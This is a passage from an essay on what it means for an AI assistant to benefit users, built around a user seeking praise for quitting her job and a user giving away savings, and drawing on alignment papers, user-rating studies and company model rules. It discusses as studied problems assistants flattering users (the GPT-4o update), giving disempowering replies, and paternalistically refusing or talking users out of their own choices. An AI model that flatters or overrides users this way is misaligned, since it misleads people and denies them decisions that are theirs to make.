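Her well-being is the hardest to judge. If she hates accountancy and would make close friends in the campaign, even a hedonist would tell her to go. If she loves her job and the campaign would exhaust her, a hedonist would tell her to stay, while a desire theorist might tell her to go if she cares enough about the children. An objective-list theorist would have to weigh what she might achieve against the security and free time she would lose. The assistant has only one message from her, so it can't know which of these descriptions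 fits.

So the only thing praise reliably does is satisfy her. Protecting her interests isn't a safe substitute, because if the vote is in six weeks, the reply that best protects her savings could keep her from doing what she most wants to do.

### Gabriel's list of targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), published five years before the update, Iason Gabriel distinguished six things that developers could align an AI system with and found a difficulty with each.

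| Target | What the AI does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | It may take the user too literally, as happened to King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means it to do | The user may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and people who have had little may learn to want little |
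| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Such a user could still want to harm themselves or others |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | What is best for the user may be wrong, as stealing usually is |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | People disagree about values, and someone has to choose |

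These targets give different answers for Leila too. An assistant that followed her instructions would praise the plan. One that went by informed preferences would first consider what she would want if she knew the date of the vote. Her revealed preferences could favour keeping the job if she has talked about resigning for two years but still gone to work every morning. Satisfaction with a reply isn't one of the targets. A thumbs-up shows only that she liked the reply, not that she prefers the life she would have if she took its advice, even though it resembles a revealed preference.

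Gabriel's fifth target combines two senses of benefit above, since he describes it both as what is "in my interest" and as what is best for me. He saw a lot to recommend it, because people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about what is rational to want, and an AI with this target wouldn't help its users harm themselves. But he thought it incomplete because it doesn't settle how to weigh different people's claims and may leave out things like the value of the natural world.

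He preferred values because they can combine what a user asks for with limits on what the AI will do. His example is John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Under this principle, Leila is free to resign. Values can also give weight to the children for their own sake, whether or not saving them would benefit her.

Later work kept this preference. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) objected that researchers had concentrated on aligning an AI with a single operator, and argued that society needs to agree on the principles. *Position* (2024), a paper on how humans and AI adapt to each other, restated Gabriel's list and took human values as the main goal.

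Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) made a larger change in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They held that an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of four parties (the AI, the user, the developer or society) at another's expense. It would favour the developer if it manipulated users to serve the company's goals, and society if it unduly restricted users for a collective purpose. They also counted harm to users that benefits nobody as misalignment. By OpenAI's account, the GPT-4o update was a case of this last kind, a mistake the company soon reversed. A company that knowingly kept a flattering model because people used it more would be favouring itself.

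Developers commonly want assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. A 2021 paper proposed this standard and justified it by appeal to human interests. Gabriel and colleagues also objected that the paper never defined "interest". If well-being has several parts, such as health, education and happiness, these can conflict, and someone has to decide which comes first. They added that the standard gives little weight to justice, beauty or truth when people pursue these for their own sake, as Leila does in her campaign.

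They proposed four values for relationships between users and assistants: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Flourishing meant that a relationship should let people develop into who they want to be. A year before the GPT-4o update, they warned that an assistant that always agreed with its users would flatter them in the short term and discourage them from questioning their own assumptions.

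Gabriel and colleagues also wanted assistants to benefit a user "when they ask to be benefitted, in the way they expect to be benefitted". This protects Leila from an assistant that decides what is good for her, but not from flattery, since she asked for praise and expected to get it. The criterion therefore works only together with the other values. Gabriel and colleagues took no position on whether assistants should try to raise users' well-being or only avoid reducing it.

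### Which conversations people rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers called a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They couldn't observe what users really valued, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. A smaller model discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a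 human's. The rates are still rough, because this test is lenient. A model that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic found them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Claude told some users that their partners were "toxic", and wrote messages that others seem to have sent word for word to family members or former partners. People usually asked for this, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?"

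Users had rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike.

The ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted value judgments or taken actions that weren't their own. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. This complicates OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, because someone who never discovers that a belief is false may be satisfied with it for years.

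The comparison doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering replies. The researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer, and users who rate replies may not be typical. Lonely or frightened users might also be more grateful for help of any quality.

A further experiment suggests that training need not copy the bias in users' button ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then used an RLHF scoring model, meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the highest-scoring ones. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the scoring model neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged them.

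The researchers deliberately measured something other than well-being. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person is deciding whether to quit a job. Talking to Claude disempowers them if it leads them to put titles or pay above things they value more, such as creative fulfilment. By this standard, an assistant that kept bringing Leila back to her pension until she stopped thinking about the children would have disempowered her, even if she ended up richer and happier. She would be empowered if she understood the risks and resigned because of her own values, even if that left her worse off.

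### Flourishing as the target

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current training rewards what people like in the moment and misses how months of use affect them. They want developers to replace short-term approval with a target that takes account of the long-term well-being of individuals and society. They review evidence on four parts of well-being: thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each, an immediate benefit can come with later harm. For example, an assistant can relieve loneliness while making other people seem to take more effort by comparison. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first and then gradually lost expertise.

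Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, compare AI safety with psychology before the field began to study happiness and strengths as well as mental illness. They argue that an AI system can avoid every listed harm without doing anyone much good. They want systems that support human and ecological flourishing, which for people includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They recognise that this could become paternalistic, and warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. They propose letting users and communities decide what flourishing means for them. Some people might choose a system that just follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term goals.

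Anyone who took these proposals seriously would have had a reason to distrust the GPT-4o ratings. But an assistant trained to raise its users' well-being could make a different mistake about Leila. Suppose her campaign would close the smelter but leave her poorer, lonelier and no happier for the rest of her life. If developers could measure her well-being perfectly over all those years and rewarded the assistant for increasing it, the assistant would learn to talk her out of the campaign. Thumbs-up ratings were a poor target because users can be pleased without being better off. Well-being would also be a poor target, because people can care about things that don't make them better off. Measuring her well-being over a longer period wouldn't help, because her loss is permanent.

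Denton and colleagues could reply that they care about society too, so the children's health would count in favour of the campaign. That gives the right answer for Leila, but it would also give the assistant a reason to urge her colleagues to resign and join her, although they want to keep their jobs. The reply doesn't help people whose causes aren't about anyone's welfare, like the man who goes hungry to build a monument to his god.

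Laukkonen and colleagues have a better reply. On their view, Leila can include closing the smelter in her own idea of flourishing, so the assistant would help her. But if flourishing covers whatever a user cares about, it no longer measures how well off she is. A company could report that her flourishing had risen in the year she lost her savings and her friends. Sen objected when economists broadened utility in the same way.

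The timing of users' choice of assistant also matters. In January, Leila might ask for an assistant that looks after her well-being, because she sleeps badly and wants to be held to a bedtime. But she hasn't agreed to let it count the campaign as a threat to her sleep when she mentions the smelter in May. Gabriel and colleagues raise a similar problem about consent, since people can't foresee when they sign up all the ways they will use an assistant.

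Measurements of well-being could still help the company judge the product as a whole. If people who talk to an assistant every night become lonelier over a year, and similar non-users don't, the company has good reason to change it. It can do this without training the model to steer each user towards whatever would make that user happiest. If Scanlon is right, strangers have no general duty to do that for each other either.

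An assistant could tell Leila that her savings will last four months and that she should check when the council votes. It could also say which parts of her plan seem good and ask whether she wants help with a budget or the resignation letter. Some users would give this reply a thumbs-down, so the assistant's developers would need another way to tell that it was good.

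## A user who wants to give away most of their savings

An assistant could answer Leila honestly and leave the resignation to her, but some assistants can also carry out requests, such as moving money. Suppose Ines has $60,000 in savings and asks an assistant with access to her bank account to help her give $50,000 to charity. Her story has four versions. In the first, she has planned the gift for years. In the second, she decided on it last night and hasn't slept. In the third, a group she recently met online is urging her to give. In the fourth, she has two children to support.

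Her opening message is the same in every version of the case, so the assistant can't tell which one it is dealing with until it learns more. Of the four ways to benefit a user, only helping her achieve her goal clearly favours the gift. Losing the money is bad for her interests. Nobody can say whether the gift would raise or lower her well-being, because the experiments on giving and happiness used gifts of a few dollars.

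### What the companies' rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that apply to how their models respond to choices like this. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say Claude should respect people's right to make their own choices, "even if this potentially means harming themselves or their interests". If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, or decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Claude should also care about a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest.

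Anthropic's summary of the constitution describes users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". This doesn't quite fit Ines, who may know that the gift is bad for her and want to make it anyway. The rule about personal choices fits her better, because it protects people's choices even when they harm themselves.

Her instruction doesn't remove all of the assistant's responsibility. Askell and colleagues compare a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative with one who does it because the client told him to. They think the obedient adviser is less culpable, though he may still have behaved wrongly.

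On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of the rules for its models in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five main values in the new version is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Ines. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. On reflection, someone might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves their "deeper commitments". A model can raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as "a decision the user has already made".

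The mention of deeper commitments matters because people tend to assume that reflection makes others more prudent. If Ines has believed for years that she should give away most of her money, and is hesitating tonight because she has seen a nice flat, reflection could lead her to make the gift.

Neither company's published rules settle her case. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because waiting until morning harms nobody. The law professor Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that Anthropic describes its more specific guidelines, such as those on psychological advice, only briefly and abstractly. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model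 Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports, so the rules are only a rough guide to what an assistant would do.

### A plan she has held for years

Suppose Ines decided six years ago to give away most of what she saved before turning 40. She has a permanent teaching job and no debts, and her sister has heard about the plan many times. She may mention some of this, or the assistant may remember it from earlier conversations.

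The assistant should ask which charity she has in mind and whether she expects any large expenses soon. It should tell her that the remaining $10,000 would last about five months if she lost her job, since she spends about $2,000 a month. It should also mention that charities rarely have to return a gift. If she lives in the United States, she can generally deduct cash gifts only up to 60% of her income in one year, and can deduct the rest over up to five more years. On an income of $70,000, she could deduct at most $42,000 this year.

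Then the assistant should help. It can check that the charity is registered, look at its accounts and prepare the payment for her to approve. It should not keep asking whether she is sure, or promise that she will feel wonderful afterwards. She has spent six years making this decision, so the assistant is unlikely to think of an objection she hasn't.

Some assistants might try to talk her out of it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's ability to shape their own future. For each behaviour, one model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another marked the replies out of ten. In one set of messages, the user cares a lot about something odd, such as palindromes, and has to choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. Replies lost points for steering the user towards the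 ordinary benefit instead of accepting what the user valued. The average score was 42%.

This is only indirect evidence about Ines. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values partly to avoid triggering the models' safety filters, and a model that argues with someone about palindromes may not argue with someone about charity. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the test resembles her situation in one important way, since the user knowingly gives up money for something they care about more.

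If Ines asks the assistant to choose the charity, she will probably get much the same advice as everyone else. In May 2026 an informal tester asked ten versions of the leading chatbots where they would give money if they had some. Nine put global health charities first or second, and five explicitly reasoned from the idea of doing as much good as possible. Other people got similar answers in French and Spanish, and from Chinese models. But the wording can change the answer. When someone wrote as a parent who had just taken a son to hospital and wanted to do more for others, Gemini's replies showed no sign of this reasoning.

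Global health is a reasonable suggestion, since many donors would be glad to learn how much further their money can go there. But if Ines has been saving for the hospice where her father died, she hasn't asked for a better cause. The assistant can mention once, if she seems open to it, that the same sum might save several lives elsewhere, and then help her give to the hospice. Askell and colleagues point out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

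### A decision she made last night

In this version Ines writes at 5:40 in the morning. She says that she hasn't slept, that everything became clear to her at about three, and that the money has to go today. Perhaps she watched a film about a famine and felt ashamed of her savings. She could be manic, since people in a manic episode need little sleep, feel unusually certain and often spend recklessly. She could also be suicidal, because people sometimes give away what they own before an attempt.

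The assistant should ask how long she has been awake and whether something happened yesterday. If she sounds hopeless, or writes as though she won't need money any more, it should ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is, the gift can wait, and the assistant should help her reach a crisis line or someone who can be with her.

If she is only tired and moved, it should decline to send $50,000 that morning, explain why, and promise to help on Thursday if she still wants to go ahead. It should tell her that the charity will be just as glad of the money next week. It can write down her reasons while they are fresh, suggest some charities and set a reminder for Thursday. If she can't bear to do nothing, it could help her send an amount she wouldn't miss, such as $500.

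Refusing to make the payment overrides her wishes for a few days. This is justified because the delay does her very little harm, the payment may be impossible to reverse, and lack of sleep impairs anyone's judgment. She can also log in to her bank and send the money herself. The assistant mustn't extend the delay because it still dislikes the plan. If it keeps finding new reasons to wait, it will have replaced her decision with its own prediction that she would regret the gift, which OpenAI's rules forbid. Doctors who assess hunger strikers also look for a choice that stays stable over time, but they don't require it to match their own.

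OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates are rough because such conversations are rare and hard to identify.

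Signs of psychosis or mania are rare among users, so even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one catches 90% of users who have these signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, about 70 have the signs, and the detector catches 63 of them. It also flags about 1,000 people who are fine, so only about 6% of its alarms are correct. If the assistant refuses to help everyone flagged, it will offend roughly 16 healthy people for every unwell person it protects. Most people will tolerate a kind question much better. Ines wrote at dawn about a sudden, urgent gift, which is stronger evidence than the average user gives, so a short delay is reasonable for her even though it wouldn't be for everyone the detector flags.

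Askell and colleagues warn against using one fixed response for every emotional conversation. They worry that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help, Claude might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. A helpline number is useful to someone in danger, but a tired person who has just watched a sad film may take it as a way of ending the conversation. Ending the conversation is worse still when someone may be in danger. According to Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026), Claude can end conversations with persistently abusive users, but it won't do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

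Assistants can't respond to any of this unless they ask questions. Sturgeon and colleagues also gave the models requests that lacked crucial information and checked whether they asked for it. The average score was 24%, and 12 of the older models scored under 10%. But the newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. So assistants seem to have become much more willing to ask, at least when a request obviously leaves something out. Ines's request doesn't obviously leave anything out, since "give $50,000 to this charity" is a complete instruction.

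### A plan that came from a new online group

Now suppose Ines joined an online group against poverty six weeks ago. Its members post how much they have given. The organiser, who says he gave up a career in banking to help the poor, privately suggested she give $50,000 and wants it by Friday in cryptocurrency.

The assistant should ask who will hold the money, who chose the amount and what will happen if she misses the deadline. It should tell her that cryptocurrency payments are very hard to recover, and that scammers often rely on urgency and private messages. It can look for the group in the charity register, find established charities that do the same work, and help her write to the organiser to ask for the group's accounts.

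If the assistant can't find out who controls the account, it should decline to send the money. Ines wants to help poor people, and a payment to a swindler wouldn't do that, so refusing protects her goal as well as her savings and isn't paternalism in the usual sense. Her goal would still be a reason to refuse if she were a billionaire.

An assistant might be too slow to suspect the organiser. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The model answered as survey respondents, rating the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Shi compared its ratings with those of people who had read the same story.

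When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did, and his self-interest about one point lower. It also rated his wish to harm the colleague lower. Four recent Claude models erred in the same directions, by widely varying amounts. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8% and 16% of people suggested, in their own words, that he wanted to hurt or embarrass his colleagues. Gemma suggested this in at most 1% of its answers.

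Wu and Shi looked for the cause by measuring how strongly the model's internal activity represented each motive. The low ratings for selfishness and malice matched weak internal signals, so the model wasn't underreporting them. But its ratings for duty and concern for others were much higher than its internal signals reflected. Training a model to speak kindly of people could plausibly cause this gap, though the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

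The doctor is fictional, so nobody knows his real motives, and people may be too cynical about him. But if assistants give the same benefit of the doubt to a stranger who wants $50,000 in cryptocurrency, the mistake could be expensive. Another of Wu and Shi's results suggests a partial remedy. When they added a sentence saying the employee had a grudge, Gemma mentioned a wish to harm in at least 55% of its answers. The model could recognise a bad motive when it had a reason to, so asking Ines who controls the account might be enough to change its view of the organiser.

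The group may also be honest. Suppose it is a church or a giving club, and the money would go straight to a registered charity. Ines's new friends have still influenced her, but a recent convert's values can be her own. The assistant could ask whether she would still give if the group never found out. If she says yes, she isn't giving to win its approval. If she says no, she may still decide to go ahead, as the blogger Scott Alexander did when he donated a kidney partly so that people would like him more. The assistant should then ask whether $50,000 is more than she wants to pay for the group's good opinion, and help her give whatever amount she chooses.

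The assistant can also suggest that she use the deadline to test the group, by telling them she will decide in a month. Friends who care about the poor will be disappointed at worst. If they threaten to expel her, she will have learned this about them before losing any money.

### Two children at home

In the last version, Ines has planned the gift for years but has two children, aged six and nine. Her husband works part-time, and the family spends $5,000 a month. The savings would cover a year without income, and the $10,000 left after the gift would cover two months.

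The children would share the risk and haven't chosen it, so rules about people who risk only themselves don't apply here. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to people outside the conversation, and compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes. The comparison is too strict for most family decisions. Parents risk their children's security when they start businesses or move abroad, and no code specifies how much a family must save. But the assistant has a better reason to speak up than if Ines lived alone.

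It should ask whether the savings belong to both parents, whether her husband agrees and how secure their jobs are. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a set of draft rules from a research organisation, recommends such questions. Someone facing a big decision may need to hear that they shouldn't make it alone or in a hurry. The draft also recommends raising other people's interests as a separate point, so that the user can see what the adviser is doing. In a small informal test, Forethought found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly went straight into detailed analysis and rarely questioned how the person was going about the decision. The test used four scenarios, most of them about powerful officials and executives, so it can't show how often this happens with ordinary users.

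The assistant should then tell Ines how many months the remaining money would last and offer alternatives. If the family wants to keep six months' expenses, she can give $30,000 now and the other $20,000 later. If the family saves $10,000 a year, she can give that amount every year for five years and still have $60,000 at the end. The charity would get the full $50,000 either way, but the delay matters if people need the help now.

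If Ines asks for help hiding the gift from her husband, or taking his share without permission, the assistant should refuse, because the money isn't hers alone to give. If both parents have thought it through and still want to give $50,000, it should help them. It can mention once that it would keep a larger reserve for the children.

### Talking people out of giving, and into it

An assistant can make a mistake by talking Ines out of something she has good reason to do, or by nudging her into a sacrifice she wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

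Talking Ines out of it mostly harms people who aren't in the conversation. By the estimate Alexander used when he compared kidney donation with mosquito nets, $50,000 spent on nets gives others at least 50 more years of healthy life. It also harms her to abandon a plan she has cared about for six years because a machine made it sound reckless, even if she ends up richer.

If the assistant nudges her into a gift, she bears the harm, which is worse if she trusted the assistant to be on her side. A gift is also harder to undo than a delay, because she usually can't get the money back, but she can still give it next month if she waits. This is a good reason to prefer a short delay when in doubt, though a weaker one than it seems, because people who put off a generous act often never get round to it.

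Companies have a reason to be more afraid of helping Ines give away her savings than of discouraging her. If she regrets the gift, she can complain to a journalist or sue, but the families who would have slept under the nets will never know that an assistant discouraged her. Developers who respond only to complaints will therefore make their assistants too protective. Askell and colleagues seem aware of this danger, since they insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

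Testing can reveal which way an assistant leans. Sturgeon and colleagues also included messages in which a user asks a model to make an important decision for them and promises to act on the answer. Models scored well if they left the decision to the user. The published averages cover both this test and the one about unusual values for three developers:

| Developer | Respecting an unusual value | Leaving an important decision to the user |
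|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25.1% | 59.5% |
| Meta | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| xAI | 52.0% | 17.8% |

Google's models scored 42.5% on leaving decisions to the user, and OpenAI's scored 26.1%. Anthropic's models were best at declining to decide for people and worst at accepting their odd values, and xAI's were nearly the opposite. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this is because respecting a strange value mostly requires following instructions, whereas declining to decide requires resisting them. If so, training an assistant to push back more could protect Ines if she is sleepless, but annoy her more if she has planned her gift for years. Three developers are too few to establish this, but anyone who tests for only one of the mistakes could easily make the other more common.

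The scores also depend on what the researchers count as a fault. Under Forethought's draft, an adviser would give a recommendation if it knew enough and the user asked for one. Typical replies in the test expressed hesitation and then recommended something, which a user could reasonably find helpful. Ordinary people agreed only moderately with the model that marked the replies, and even less with one another.

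The assistant could avoid both mistakes by staying neutral about whether people should give. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a general argument for something similar. It treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, but not one that models should pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people. A model that pursued humanity's benefit on its own might urge every user with savings to give them away.

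An assistant can lean one way while saying only true things. It might tell Ines how many months of rent she is giving up but not what the charity will do with the money, or describe the children who will sleep under nets but leave out the rent. A neutral assistant would have to tell her both. Developers could compare how it treats a gift with how it treats other ways of spending the same sum. If it simply compares boats when someone with $60,000 asks for help buying a $50,000 one, it shouldn't ask Ines whether she has spoken to a therapist.

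A neutral assistant can still mention giving. Forethought would have it suggest work that helps others as one option for someone who is bored with their job and unsure what to do next. If someone inherits $60,000 and asks what people do with that much money, the assistant should mention charity along with a pension and a deposit on a house. It shouldn't bring up charity if they only ask which savings account pays the most interest.

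Friction means putting small obstacles in the way of a choice, such as a question or a waiting period. The argument for it is that the assistant doesn't know which version of Ines it is talking to. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose that 900 of the people who ask for help giving $50,000 have thought about it carefully, and 100 are exhausted, under pressure or about to pay a swindler. The following figures are invented too:

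- If the assistant simply helps, the 100 lose $5 million that they would rather have kept.
- If it asks a couple of questions and suggests a short delay when the answers are worrying, it might save half of the 100 from losing $2.5 million. It might also put off one in a hundred of the others, which would cost charities $450,000.
- If it refuses, it might stop 80 of the 100 and save them $4 million. But it might also put off one in ten of the others, which would cost charities $4.5 million.

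Asking questions has the best result if a dollar is worth as much to a charity as to the person who keeps it. But this depends heavily on who sends the request. If 500 of the 1,000 senders were in trouble, refusing would be better than asking questions, because it would save them $20 million and cost charities $2.5 million. The assistant can therefore treat a message sent at 5:40 in the morning differently from the same message on a Sunday afternoon, and it should stop adding obstacles once it learns that the sender has planned the gift for six years.

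The case for helping without asking questions is that Ines is an adult and the money is hers. A bank clerk who demanded to know her reasons would be rude, and many people prefer a machine because it doesn't judge them. This argument is convincing once the assistant knows she has planned the gift and isn't risking anyone else's security. It is less convincing for her first message, when the assistant doesn't yet know whether she chose the gift freely. If she says she has thought it through and doesn't want questions, the assistant should normally believe her, mention anything important she may not know, such as the tax limit, and help.

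Ines could also choose the friction herself by telling the assistant, on a calm day in January, to make her wait a week before any payment over $5,000. She would know what she was agreeing to, because this rule specifies the act and the length of the delay, unlike a general request to look after her well-being. The rule would work only if cancelling it also took a week, since otherwise she could cancel it at 5:40 in the morning. She could also tell the assistant not to argue with her about giving to charity.
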